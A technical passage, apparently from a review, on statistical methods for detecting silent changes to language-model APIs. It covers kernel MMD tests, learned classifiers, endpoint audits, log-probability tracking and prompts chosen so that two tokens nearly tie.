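The deep kernel did best in every row, though only slightly on the Higgs data. The Gaussian kernel, with only one learned parameter, beat both classifier tests on that data at 5,000 measurements. The logit test also did worse than the accuracy test in that row, so using the continuous output will probably help, but it isn't guaranteed to.

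Liu and colleagues credit part of the deep kernel's success to training directly for power. When they trained the same kernel to classify instead, its average over four benchmarks fell from 76% to 60%. This seems to conflict with the proof by Kübler and colleagues, but that proof concerns the best possible function and applies less to what a network learns from a few hundred examples. The ranking also varies. On the image-alteration benchmark, Kübler and colleagues found that the deep kernel detected 48% of alterations with 500 images per sample, compared with 62% for their default automated test.

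Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, recover some of what is lost by splitting the data. They first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each output and then reconstructs it, on all the data, including the held-out part. This training doesn't use the labels that show which sample each output came from. Shuffling the labels would therefore leave the autoencoder unchanged, so the permutation test still controls false positives. Only the second stage, which learns to tell the samples apart, has to leave out the held-out data.

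With 200 digits per sample, this raised the power of the logit test from 25% to 49% and that of the deep kernel from 29% to 42%. The deep kernel's 29% is about half the 55.5% in the table for what looks like the same comparison. The two studies may differ because they count training images differently, so results are safer to compare within a study than across studies.

Even a learned test depends on the inputs a person chooses. Kübler and colleagues ran their test on raw pixels and again on the outputs of an existing image classifier. With 100 images, the test detected a missing category 77% of the time using the classifier's outputs and 50% of the time using raw pixels. But with 10,000 images, it detected faint noise 3% of the time using the classifier's outputs and 80% of the time using raw pixels. The classifier had learned to ignore noise, so the test could not detect it from the classifier's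 outputs. A text embedding can hide changes from a discriminator in the same way.

### Recognizing a model by its writing

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, in which Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all to the same prompts, and held out 1,000 per model for testing. A fine-tuned text-embedding model identified the right one of the five 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For the hardest pair, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, accuracy was 97.2%, which by the formula above implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.94.

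To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy, five models (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 |
| Words in random order | 88.9 |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1 |
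| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

Another language model, such as GPT-4o mini, wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries. Word choice alone accounts for most of the classifiers' accuracy, since scrambling the word order lowered accuracy by only about six points once punctuation and formatting were removed. But the content of the models' responses must also differ, because the classifiers still did well on the Chinese translations.

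The classifier relied mainly on clues other than length. In a separate experiment with four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words. Such a limit would have removed most of word count's advantage in Dima and colleagues' test, but a trained classifier can use other clues.

The patterns also carry over to new prompts. Classifiers trained on one of four prompt collections and tested on another were right at least 88% of the time.

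Much of this does not need a neural network. A logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word or two-word phrase, identified the right one of the five chatbots 85.5% of the time. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues similarly found in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* that simple classifiers using short word sequences and parts of speech are very good at detecting machine-written text. These are still learned discriminators, because they learn their weights from training data, but a person can read the features they use.

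An auditor with 250 answers a month is unlikely to reach 97% accuracy. Sun and colleagues trained on 10,000 answers per model, and accuracy kept improving until about that number. They also distinguished models from different companies, whereas an auditor checking for a silent update has to distinguish a model from its updated version.

### Two versions of one model

Little published work trains a discriminator on two versions of the same language model, and much of it concerns compression rather than the retraining that customers worry about.

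Sun and colleagues' classifier separated the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8% accuracy. When they fine-tuned two copies of the raw model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, accuracy was 98.9%. Heavy retraining is therefore easy to detect. Accuracy was lower between pairs of four Qwen2.5 sizes, ranging from 63% to 86%, and never exceeded 60% when one Llama model was run with different methods of choosing the next token.

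Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to distinguish four models from copies compressed to 8-bit numbers. They used two compression formats and four kinds of classifier, and trained each classifier on 10,000 answers per version. All 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%. With 2,000 held-out answers, a single test needs an accuracy of about 51.8% to raise an alarm, so none of the classifiers would have raised one. A classifier with a true accuracy of 53% would have done so about 85% of the time. If 8-bit compression changed the answers, these classifiers could barely detect it. Gao and colleagues' kernel, which is fixed rather than learned, had the same difficulty and detected an 8-bit copy hardly more often than it raised false alarms.

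Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, added 4-bit copies and fine-tuned models to recognize whether a text came from the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version. Given one text at a time, a model was right about 38% of the time, where chance is 33%. Given all three versions' answers to the same question, it was right about 60% of the time and picked out the 4-bit answer in more than 85% of cases, although it still confused 8-bit with 16-bit. Answers to different questions can vary enough to hide a small loss of quality, and comparing answers to the same question removes that variation.

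An auditor could use this format by giving a discriminator one March answer and one June answer to the same prompt and having it identify which is which. If the model's behavior hasn't changed, the discriminator will be right about half the time.

The compressed versions were much easier to tell apart by their internal activations, also called hidden states. Izawa and colleagues gave all three versions identical prompts and trained a simple linear classifier on these activations. Its accuracy jumped from chance to nearly 100% after the first compressed layer. A company can use this signal to test its own models, but a customer who receives only text can't. The classifier also detects only a difference in computation, and the answers may be just as good.

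### When the difference comes from the auditor

A discriminator learns whatever separates the two samples, including differences that the auditor introduced. If the June script has a lower length limit, some June answers will stop in mid-sentence and the classifier will learn to detect the truncation. A date inserted by the prompt template can appear in the answers and reveal which month they came from. If several coding requests fail in June, the classifier can learn to assign answers containing code to March. In each case the samples differ even though the model may not have changed. A hand-picked feature can pick up such differences too, as word count would with the length limit, but only when they affect what it measures.

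The auditor can prevent the third problem by collecting the same number of answers to each prompt in both months. If some answers are missing, the auditor can shuffle the month labels within each prompt. A classifier that has only learned which prompts are rarer in June then gains no advantage, because its score for a prompt is the same in both months.

The auditor can also split the data by prompt, putting all answers to a given prompt in either the training set or the held-out set. The classifier then can't succeed by memorizing the topics of particular prompts, so an above-chance result means that what it learned carries over to unseen prompts. However, this split will miss a change confined to a single prompt, because that prompt can't be in both sets.

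*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that matching conditions is harder in long conversations. It considers a reseller that sends the first turns of a conversation to the model the customer paid for and the rest to a cheaper one. Tian trained classifiers on eleven models' answers, split by starting prompt so that no classifier scored a conversation it had trained on. The main classifier recognized Claude Haiku standing in for Claude Sonnet 87% of the time when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% of the time when Haiku took over after Sonnet's first four turns, because it had picked up Sonnet's style from those turns. Adding examples of such handoffs to the training data raised detection only to 62%.

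Conversation history can also cause false alarms. Tian compared answers that nine models gave late in a conversation with reference answers from fresh conversations. A fixed-kernel MMD test rejected each model in at least 55% of repetitions, although none had been swapped.

The remedy is to give the official model the same history. At each audited turn, the auditor sends it the conversation so far several times and ranks the suspect reply among the official ones, using a classifier's score or any other score. If the same model wrote all the replies, the suspect reply is equally likely to take any rank. With two commercial models, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations without a substitution and caught 81% of substitutions after four audited replies. The test requires identical sampling settings and assumes that the official model is genuine. An auditor who suspects the official service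 has no such reference and would have to record answers to a fixed set of conversation histories in March, then replay the same histories in June.

One can check for nuisances nobody thought of by training a discriminator to tell apart two batches from the March model, collected on different days or with the two versions of the script. If it beats chance, the batches differ because of how they were collected.

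### Finding out what the discriminator found

A discriminator can detect a change without identifying it as, say, a change in refusal rate. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest that the auditor look at the held-out answers the classifier classified with the most confidence. In the advertising case, these would be reviews that recommend the company. Kübler and colleagues demonstrated the idea by removing every zero from one set of handwritten digits and displaying the images with the highest and lowest scores. But they already knew what they had removed, whereas a person reading chatbot answers may see several plausible patterns and pick the wrong one.

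An auditor can read the weights of a simple classifier directly. In Sun and colleagues' logistic regression, the weights marked "certainly", "such as" and "overall" as typical of ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" as typical of Claude. With these weights, the classifier identified the right chatbot for 85.5% of held-out answers, which gives the explanation some support. However, the weights don't explain the neural network that reached 95.1% on the same words.

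Sun and colleagues also asked a language model to act as a judge and describe the differences. The judge read pairs of answers to the same prompt, commented on their tone, content and other features, and condensed its comments into a short profile of each chatbot. The profiles described ChatGPT as detailed and descriptive, and Claude as concise and direct. They are easy to read, but the judge worked without the classifier, so they may describe differences that the classifier did not use. Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with other judges. A stricter check would test whether someone can sort new answers by model using only the profiles.

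*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, presents a test that uses a model's hidden states to compare a batch of incoming prompts with a batch known to be free of attacks. The test returns an anomaly score and the features that account for it. On a set of prompts designed to defeat a Llama 3 model's safety training, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features fell into two groups, one for prompts that place a request inside an elaborate set-up and one for direct requests.

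In that experiment the prompts changed and the model stayed the same. When the model changes instead, retraining can alter its hidden states, so a feature found in the March model may not mean the same thing in the June model. One way around this is to have a single fixed model read both months' answers, then compare its hidden states across the two sets. Izawa and colleagues did this with their compressed models, but the classifier was right less than 40% of the time, so there was little to explain.

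The auditor can test an explanation on fresh answers, whichever method suggested it. For example, if the discriminator seems to be relying on the June model's more frequent use of "certainly", the auditor can count the word in a new batch of June answers and in March answers that weren't used in the search. That test uses "certainly" as a hand-picked feature, even though the discriminator led the auditor to it.

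## Fixed general-purpose distances between samples of text

An auditor who chooses a kernel in advance and computes the MMD between samples of whole answers doesn't need to pick features or set aside answers for training. The auditor can therefore use every answer in the test, but can't adapt the kernel to the change that occurred.

### Computing the MMD by hand

Let $y$ and $y'$ be two independent answers from the March model, and $z$ and $z'$ two from the June model. For a kernel $k$, the squared MMD is

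$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

Gretton and colleagues estimate it from $m$ March answers and $n$ June answers by averaging over pairs:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i,z_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,z_j).$$

Suppose the March answers to one prompt are "a good film", "a good book" and "a bad film", and the June answers are "the good film", "the bad book" and "the bad film". The position-counting kernel of Gao and colleagues, applied here to words, gives the three pairs of March answers scores of 2, 2 and 1, which average 5/3. The June pairs also average 5/3, and the nine pairs that mix the months average 1. The estimate is 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 1, or 4/3.

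There are 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three, and four of them give a value of at least 4/3, so the p-value is 0.2. Two of the four are the real split and its mirror image. The other two separate the "good" answers from the "bad" ones, which scores equally high under this kernel.

The estimate can be negative because the formula leaves out each answer's comparison with itself. If both months produced the same two answers, "a good film" and "the bad book", the average similarity would be 0 within each month and 1.5 between months, giving an estimate of −3. Over many repetitions, the estimate is correct on average.

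The MMD is also the largest gap between the two months' average scores that any scoring function can produce, within a class determined by the kernel. The function that produces this gap scores an answer by its average similarity to March answers minus its average similarity to June answers. An auditor can rank answers by this score to find those most typical of either month, without training anything.

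### Universal kernels and small samples

Counting matching positions can miss a complete change of behavior. Suppose the March model answers "yes, always" half the time and "no, never" the other half, while the June model answers "yes, never" half the time and "no, always" the other half. The two models never give the same answer, but each word is as common at each position in June as in March, so the squared MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

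A universal kernel rules this out, because its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Gao and colleagues tried two universal kernels for text. The one-hot kernel gives 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, and in the example above it gives a squared MMD of 1. The all-substrings kernel, which takes far longer to compute, counts how often each possible run of tokens occurs in each answer, multiplies the two counts for each run, and adds up the products.

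For numerical data, the common Gaussian kernel is universal. Gretton and colleagues give the degree-two polynomial kernel as an example of a non-universal kernel, since it can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but differently shaped tails.

The guarantee applies to the true distributions, but an auditor has only a sample. If no two answers in the whole collection match exactly, the one-hot kernel gives zero for every pair, so the estimate is zero however much the model has changed. This nearly happened when Gao and colleagues tested 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages in five languages. With about ten answers per prompt, the one-hot kernel detected a 4-bit copy 5% of the time, an 8-bit copy 4% and a watermarked copy 4%, while the position-counting kernel detected them 93%, 79% and 100% of the time. The one-hot kernel did better on programming problems,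 detecting the 4-bit copy 77% of the time, probably because short pieces of code repeat more often than prose.

A kernel based on edit distance also did poorly, detecting each of the three alterations only 14% to 16% of the time on Llama-3 8B. It scores the similarity of two answers as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Two answers that are 30 edits apart have a similarity of about $10^{-13}$, so for long answers this kernel is nearly the same as the one-hot kernel.

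The one-hot kernel works well when there are few possible outputs. *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to audit AI agents, which act by calling software tools, and records only which option the agent chose from a short list. The same choices recur often, so the kernel is practical as well as universal. But someone first had to reduce the agent's behavior to its choice of tool, so the test would not detect a change in what the agent writes to the user.

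Tests on numerical data with many dimensions have a similar problem. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the power of kernel tests falls polynomially as dimensions are added, provided the difference between the samples does not become easier to detect. This challenges the belief that kernel tests cope well with high dimensions.

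### How well the position-counting kernel works

For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues drew 25 passages of 100 characters from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French and Russian. They asked each model to continue each passage for up to 50 tokens and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. The kernel compares only answers to the same prompt. They used each model at 32-bit precision as the reference and repeated everything with ten different sets of prompts. The position-counting test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations, more than any other test they tried at that sample size.

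The median hides large differences between models. The table gives the percentage of tests that reported a change at the 5% level.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| OLMo 7B | 47 | 99 | 36 | 6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75 | 63 | 24 | 6 |
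| Gemma-2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The test easily detects compression to 4 bits in Llama but barely detects the same compression in Gemma. Some of this difference may arise because compression changes Llama's text more, so the low power on Gemma isn't necessarily a fault in the test. Cai and colleagues later ran this test on compressed copies of smaller models and found power below 20%, and usually close to 5%.

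The test was also weak against 16-bit copies, and here the kernel seems to be at fault. As the number of answers per prompt rose from 10 towards 100, tests that compare how often each exact answer occurs reached perfect power, while the position-counting test improved only slowly. The 16-bit and 32-bit versions produce different text, but mostly in ways that this kernel does not capture, so a test with a universal kernel becomes more powerful given enough data.

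Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B at a low learning rate on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time on the Wikipedia prompts, even for the model trained on code. Power was higher and rose sooner for the model trained on Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore detect retraining without knowing what the new training data was about. Gao and colleagues updated all the model's weights and did not try to hide the effects, so this was an easier case than covert fine-tuning.

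In these experiments, the threshold came from repeatedly sampling the unaltered model, which an auditor who has only stored answers cannot do. A permutation test, which can use stored answers, gave similar power.

### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one company's service for one model. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the team could get reference answers from trusted copies. Because a provider might reasonably run a model at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, the test flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions.

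Services often return text without the underlying tokens, so the kernel had to compare characters, which made the test less sensitive. With ten answers per prompt, its power to detect a 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B fell from 93% to 38%, though 50 answers per prompt raised it to 100%.

The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Testing one set of prompts cost less than a dollar, even on the most expensive endpoint. Some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers also varied less. In one example, its three continuations of a passage about a book all gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while the reference model's continuations differed from one another.

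Passing the audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Under the audit's rules, the test would almost never have flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and it would have flagged one of Llama-3.1 8B only 12% of the time. It would have flagged 8-bit copies of the two 70-billion-parameter models 100% and 92% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it compressed models, and all four of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

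### Distance and accuracy

A customer who learns that an endpoint differs from the reference will want to know whether it is worse. Gao and colleagues compared the squared MMD with the gap in accuracy across pairs of endpoints and reference versions, using 20 problems from HumanEval, an automatically graded programming test. The squared MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps ($R^2 = 0.392$). It does not show which of the two is more accurate, and some endpoints that differed from the reference were more accurate than it.

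Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B solved 68% of the problems and the 32-bit reference solved 67%, yet the test flagged the endpoint every time on the same problems. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would not have flagged it. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on what the customer does with the code.

Two models can also have similar accuracy because both fail. Perplexity's version of Llama-3.1 8B solved 6% of the problems and a 4-bit copy solved none, but the distance between their outputs was among the largest in the study. Perplexity's version wrote incorrect code, while the 4-bit copy produced nonsense, such as the word "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks.

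The audit could also make the opposite error. The 16-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B solved only 39% of the problems, compared with 67% at 32 bits and, oddly, 53% at 8 bits. The low score may be a quirk of the set-up, which used only 20 problems. But the audit accepted either the 16-bit or the 32-bit copy as genuine, so it would have passed an endpoint that matched the 16-bit copy.

Gao and colleagues recommend having a person read the answers when the distance is large. This is most useful for tasks with no automatic measure of quality.

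### Energy distance and the Stability Monitor

Instead of comparing tokens, an auditor can turn each answer into an embedding and compare the resulting lists of numbers. The Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe, does this with the energy distance. If $X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of March answers and $Y$ and $Y'$ of June answers, the energy distance is

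$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $\|X-Y\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. This is the squared MMD with similarity defined as minus the distance.

The monitor sends 800 short requests to build a set of embeddings for each prompt, called a fingerprint. It measures the energy distance between the new fingerprint and a baseline for each prompt, adds up these distances, and computes a p-value by shuffling answers within each prompt. It also accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints, so a change too small to trigger an alarm in one round can trigger one later.

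To test the monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server, took a fingerprint every hour and made one change per test without adjusting the monitor. The monitor needed only the next fingerprint to detect a switch from Qwen to Llama, an upgrade from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, a change in the software running the model and a compression from 16 to 8 bits. It needed 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In normal use the monitor takes a fingerprint every few hours, so the same temperature change could go unnoticed for days.

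These are demonstrations, not estimates of statistical power, because Leshin and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each change. They do report that each change set off exactly one alarm, with none before or after it.

On commercial services, the monitor found large differences between companies offering the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint set off an alarm, while none from Moonshot, the model's creator, did. In December the monitor correctly flagged a change in an endpoint run by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed, so the change came from the hardware rather than from retraining.

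### Why a change in spread is hard to detect

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike without necessarily changing the typical answer. *Generalized kernel two-sample tests* (Song and Chen, 2020) shows that standard MMD tests are poor at detecting this kind of change. Song and Chen simulated two samples of 50 points, each point a list of 50 numbers, and compared them using an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel. When the averages differed slightly, the test detected the difference 91% of the time. When the averages matched but one sample's variance was 10% higher, it detected the difference only 7% of the time, barely more than its false positive rate. Adding a 4% difference in variance to the difference in averages lowered the detection rate from 91% to 89%.

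A calculation with the energy distance shows why. Suppose each embedding has 50 independent numbers, with variance 1 in March and 1.1 in June. Two March answers are about 10.00 apart, two June answers about 10.49, and a March answer and a June answer about 10.25. Compared with that last distance, answers are closer together within March and further apart within June. The energy distance adds these two differences, which almost cancel, so it is only about 0.006 even though the typical distance between answers from the same month has grown by 0.49.

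Song and Chen fix this by keeping the two samples apart. Let $\alpha$ be the average similarity within March and $\beta$ the average within June. Their statistic, called GPK, is

$$\mathrm{GPK} = Z_W^2 + Z_D^2.$$

Here $Z_W$ carries the same information as the usual MMD permutation test, and for samples of equal size, $Z_D$ is the standardized difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. GPK detected differences in averages as well as the standard test did, and detected differences in spread much better. Its false positive rate was between 4.5% and 6%. The added term measures how varied each month's answers are, so an auditor worried about temperature could track it separately as a hand-picked feature.

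This weakness is probably part of why the Stability Monitor needed 18 rounds, although a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 is also small. Gao and colleagues' position-counting test detected much larger changes, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, at least 97% of the time. It compares how often each token appears at each position, and those frequencies shift when a model favors its most likely tokens more strongly.

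*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that in very high dimensions, the ordinary energy distance responds only to differences in the averages and in the total variance. It would therefore miss a model update that changed which of the embedding's numbers rise and fall together but not their averages or total variance.

### Testing several kernels at once

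A Gaussian kernel has a bandwidth, which sets how close two points must be to count as similar. Statisticians often set it to the median distance between points, but an MMD test then has little power if the samples differ on a much finer or coarser scale. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (Schrab, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces MMDAgg, which runs an MMD test at each of many bandwidths and reports a change if any of them detects one.

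MMDAgg shuffles the data to estimate how often at least one of its tests would raise a false alarm, and sets the thresholds accordingly. A Bonferroni correction would be stricter than necessary, because tests with similar bandwidths tend to give similar results. MMDAgg also needs no separate data to select a kernel. In the experiments of Schrab and colleagues, using as many as 12,000 kernels caused no visible loss of power.

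They also compared MMDAgg with Kübler and colleagues' automated classifier test on the benchmark of altered images. Both methods worked on raw pixels, and MMDAgg used a set of Laplace kernels, which resemble Gaussian ones. The table gives the percentage of alterations each method detected.

| Images per sample | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDAgg | 21 | 40 | 44 | 56 | 67 | 83 |
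| Trained classifier | 17 | 37 | 46 | 62 | 67 | 87 |

The fixed kernels did slightly better than the classifier with 50 images or fewer, and the classifier did better in most of the larger samples. Each figure comes from 300 trials, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if a classifier needs enough data before training helps. The comparison between fixed and learned methods is also fair, but it used images rather than text.

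An auditor could apply the same procedure to text by combining the position-counting, one-hot and all-substrings kernels. The combined test could detect some changes that one kernel misses, but only if at least one of the kernels is sensitive to the change. It would not necessarily prevent the cancellation that Song and Chen found, which comes from how the MMD adds its terms.

### The choices that remain

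A general-purpose distance still depends on someone's choice of which answers count as similar. If the June model began every reply with "Sure" and was otherwise unchanged, every later token would shift by one position. The position-counting kernel would then count most of the text as different, but the all-substrings kernel would still match nearly all of it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* traces an anomalous result at one provider to an even smaller difference, a missing space at the start of each answer.

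The advantage is reversed for reviews that recommend one company's products. The company's name can appear anywhere in a review, so it adds little at any single position, but the all-substrings kernel counts it wherever it occurs. Neither kernel would detect the name if the auditor cut the answers off before it appeared. Gao and colleagues cut them off at 50 tokens in their main experiments.

When a distance is computed on embeddings, whoever trained the embedding network has made much of the choice about which differences count. Leshin and colleagues chose the energy distance partly because it has no parameters to set, but the embedding network has a great many, and they do not say which network they used. A network trained to place texts with the same meaning close together may give almost the same embedding to a blunt refusal and a polite one, so the energy distance between them would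 be small.

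## Choosing what to ask and what to record

General-purpose distances and trained classifiers usually compare answers that someone might want to read, such as reviews, encyclopedia passages or code. Some researchers think it is more important to choose the right prompts and outputs to record, because a better kernel or classifier can recover very little if those outputs barely change when the model does. They first look for a prompt and an output signal that together are very sensitive to almost any change in the model, then apply a very simple test.

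### One letter in, one token out

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* takes this idea furthest. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. This prompt can detect unrelated changes because retraining or compressing a model usually alters all of its weights. A model retrained on medical questions, for example, will probably also continue "x" a little differently.

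An auditor can detect a small shift with far fewer requests by recording log probabilities than by recording only the chosen tokens. If one token's log probability falls from −0.50 to −0.53, for example, its probability falls from 60.7% to 58.9%. An auditor who saw only the chosen tokens would need nearly 12,000 replies a month to detect that shift 80% of the time. An auditor who recorded the log probability could detect it about 90% of the time with ten readings a month, if the log probability fluctuates by about 0.02 from one request to the next.

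The numbers fluctuate, so the auditor can't just check whether they are identical. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the arithmetic rounds. Successive requests may also go to different graphics processors.

The auditor therefore sends the prompt several times in each period. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average log probability of token $i$ in March and $\bar b_i$ its average in June, for each of the $m$ tokens that appear in any reply. The test statistic is the average absolute difference,

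$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest log probability on that list, because its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then turns $S$ into a p-value. (The paper's formula leaves out the added one, so it can return a p-value of exactly zero.)

The main obstacle is access. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, 164 returned log probabilities. Providers can also refuse requests for such short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

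### The TinyChange benchmark

The same paper introduces TinyChange, a benchmark for measuring how small a change a method can detect. It uses 58 altered copies of each model, ranging from almost untouched to ruined. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, each on a single chat exchange. Others lose between about a thousandth and all of their weights, or have random noise added to every weight. Five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 copies in all.

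For each copy, the experiment compared the statistics from 1,000 tests against the original model with those from 1,000 tests of the original against itself. The comparison yields a ROC AUC, which scores a detector over all thresholds. It is the chance that a test on a changed model gives a larger statistic than a test on an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The experiment compared log probabilities with two other methods. The first measured accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. The second ran Gao and colleagues' MMD test, which counts matching positions, on 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

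| Method | ROC AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, in / out | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 / 20 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 / 9,900 | $332 |
| Position-counting MMD | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 / 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap widely, so the lead of log probabilities over algebra is uncertain, but the difference in cost is clear. At GPT-4.1 prices, the yearly costs correspond to one request per prompt per hour. A test uses ten replies per prompt from each period, so at that rate the auditor waits ten hours after a change for a full sample.

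Log probabilities had a clearer lead on small changes. The MMD test reached an AUC of 0.9 only after half of the model's weights were removed, and the accuracy test only after a sixteenth were. Log probabilities reached it with about a thousandth removed, the smallest amount tried.

The accuracy test scores well partly because it measures the absolute difference in accuracy on each question and then averages those differences. A model that gained on ten questions and lost equally on ten others would have the same total score, but this test would still register the change.

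All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. According to the paper, this was because LoRA barely changed the model. In the smallest of the five models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and after 256 steps the ratio was still 250. The paper's explanation for this gap is that the add-on could change each weight matrix in only eight independent directions, so it could at best approximate the full update.

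Limiting LoRA to eight directions can explain only a small part of the 3,000-fold gap. The matrices that LoRA adapted in this model have at most 896 independent directions, and the best eight-direction approximation of a matrix keeps at least $\sqrt{8/896}$, or 9%, of its size, so the limit would shrink the update to each matrix by a factor of 11 at most. It probably matters more that the add-on covered only the attention layers and used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the same as for full fine-tuning. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* used a learning rate a hundred times higher for LoRA, and its test detected the change within the first pass through 500 examples. The TinyChange result is therefore about extremely small LoRA updates and gives little reason to think that LoRA in general escapes detection.

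### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most services return only text. For these services, Chauvin and colleagues recover much of the lost sensitivity by choosing border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. Their theory explains why these prompts work and why the temperature must be low.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ and converts them to probabilities $p$. Let $h$ be the direction in which an update moves the model's weights, and let $J_z h$ be the resulting rate of change in each token's raw score. For small changes, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test is given by

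$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma\, J_z h, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}.$$

The part after $1/\tau^2$ is a variance that measures how unevenly the update moves the scores of the tokens the model is likely to produce. If the model almost always produces the same token, this variance is close to zero, because changes in the other tokens' scores rarely affect the output.

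For an update of size $\epsilon$ and $n$ replies, the best test with false positive rate $\alpha$ misses the change with probability of about

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)\bigr).$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ raises the factor $1/\tau^2$, but it also concentrates the probability on the leading token, which reduces the variance. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero if a single token leads. If two or more tokens tie for the lead, the ratio grows without limit, unless the update moves all the tied scores by the same amount.

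Suppose a model has only two plausible tokens, and an update shifts the difference between their raw scores by 0.1. The table uses the formula to show roughly how many replies the best test needs to detect this shift 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

| Lead of the top token before the update | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 2,500 | 25 |
| 1 | 3,100 | 100,000 |

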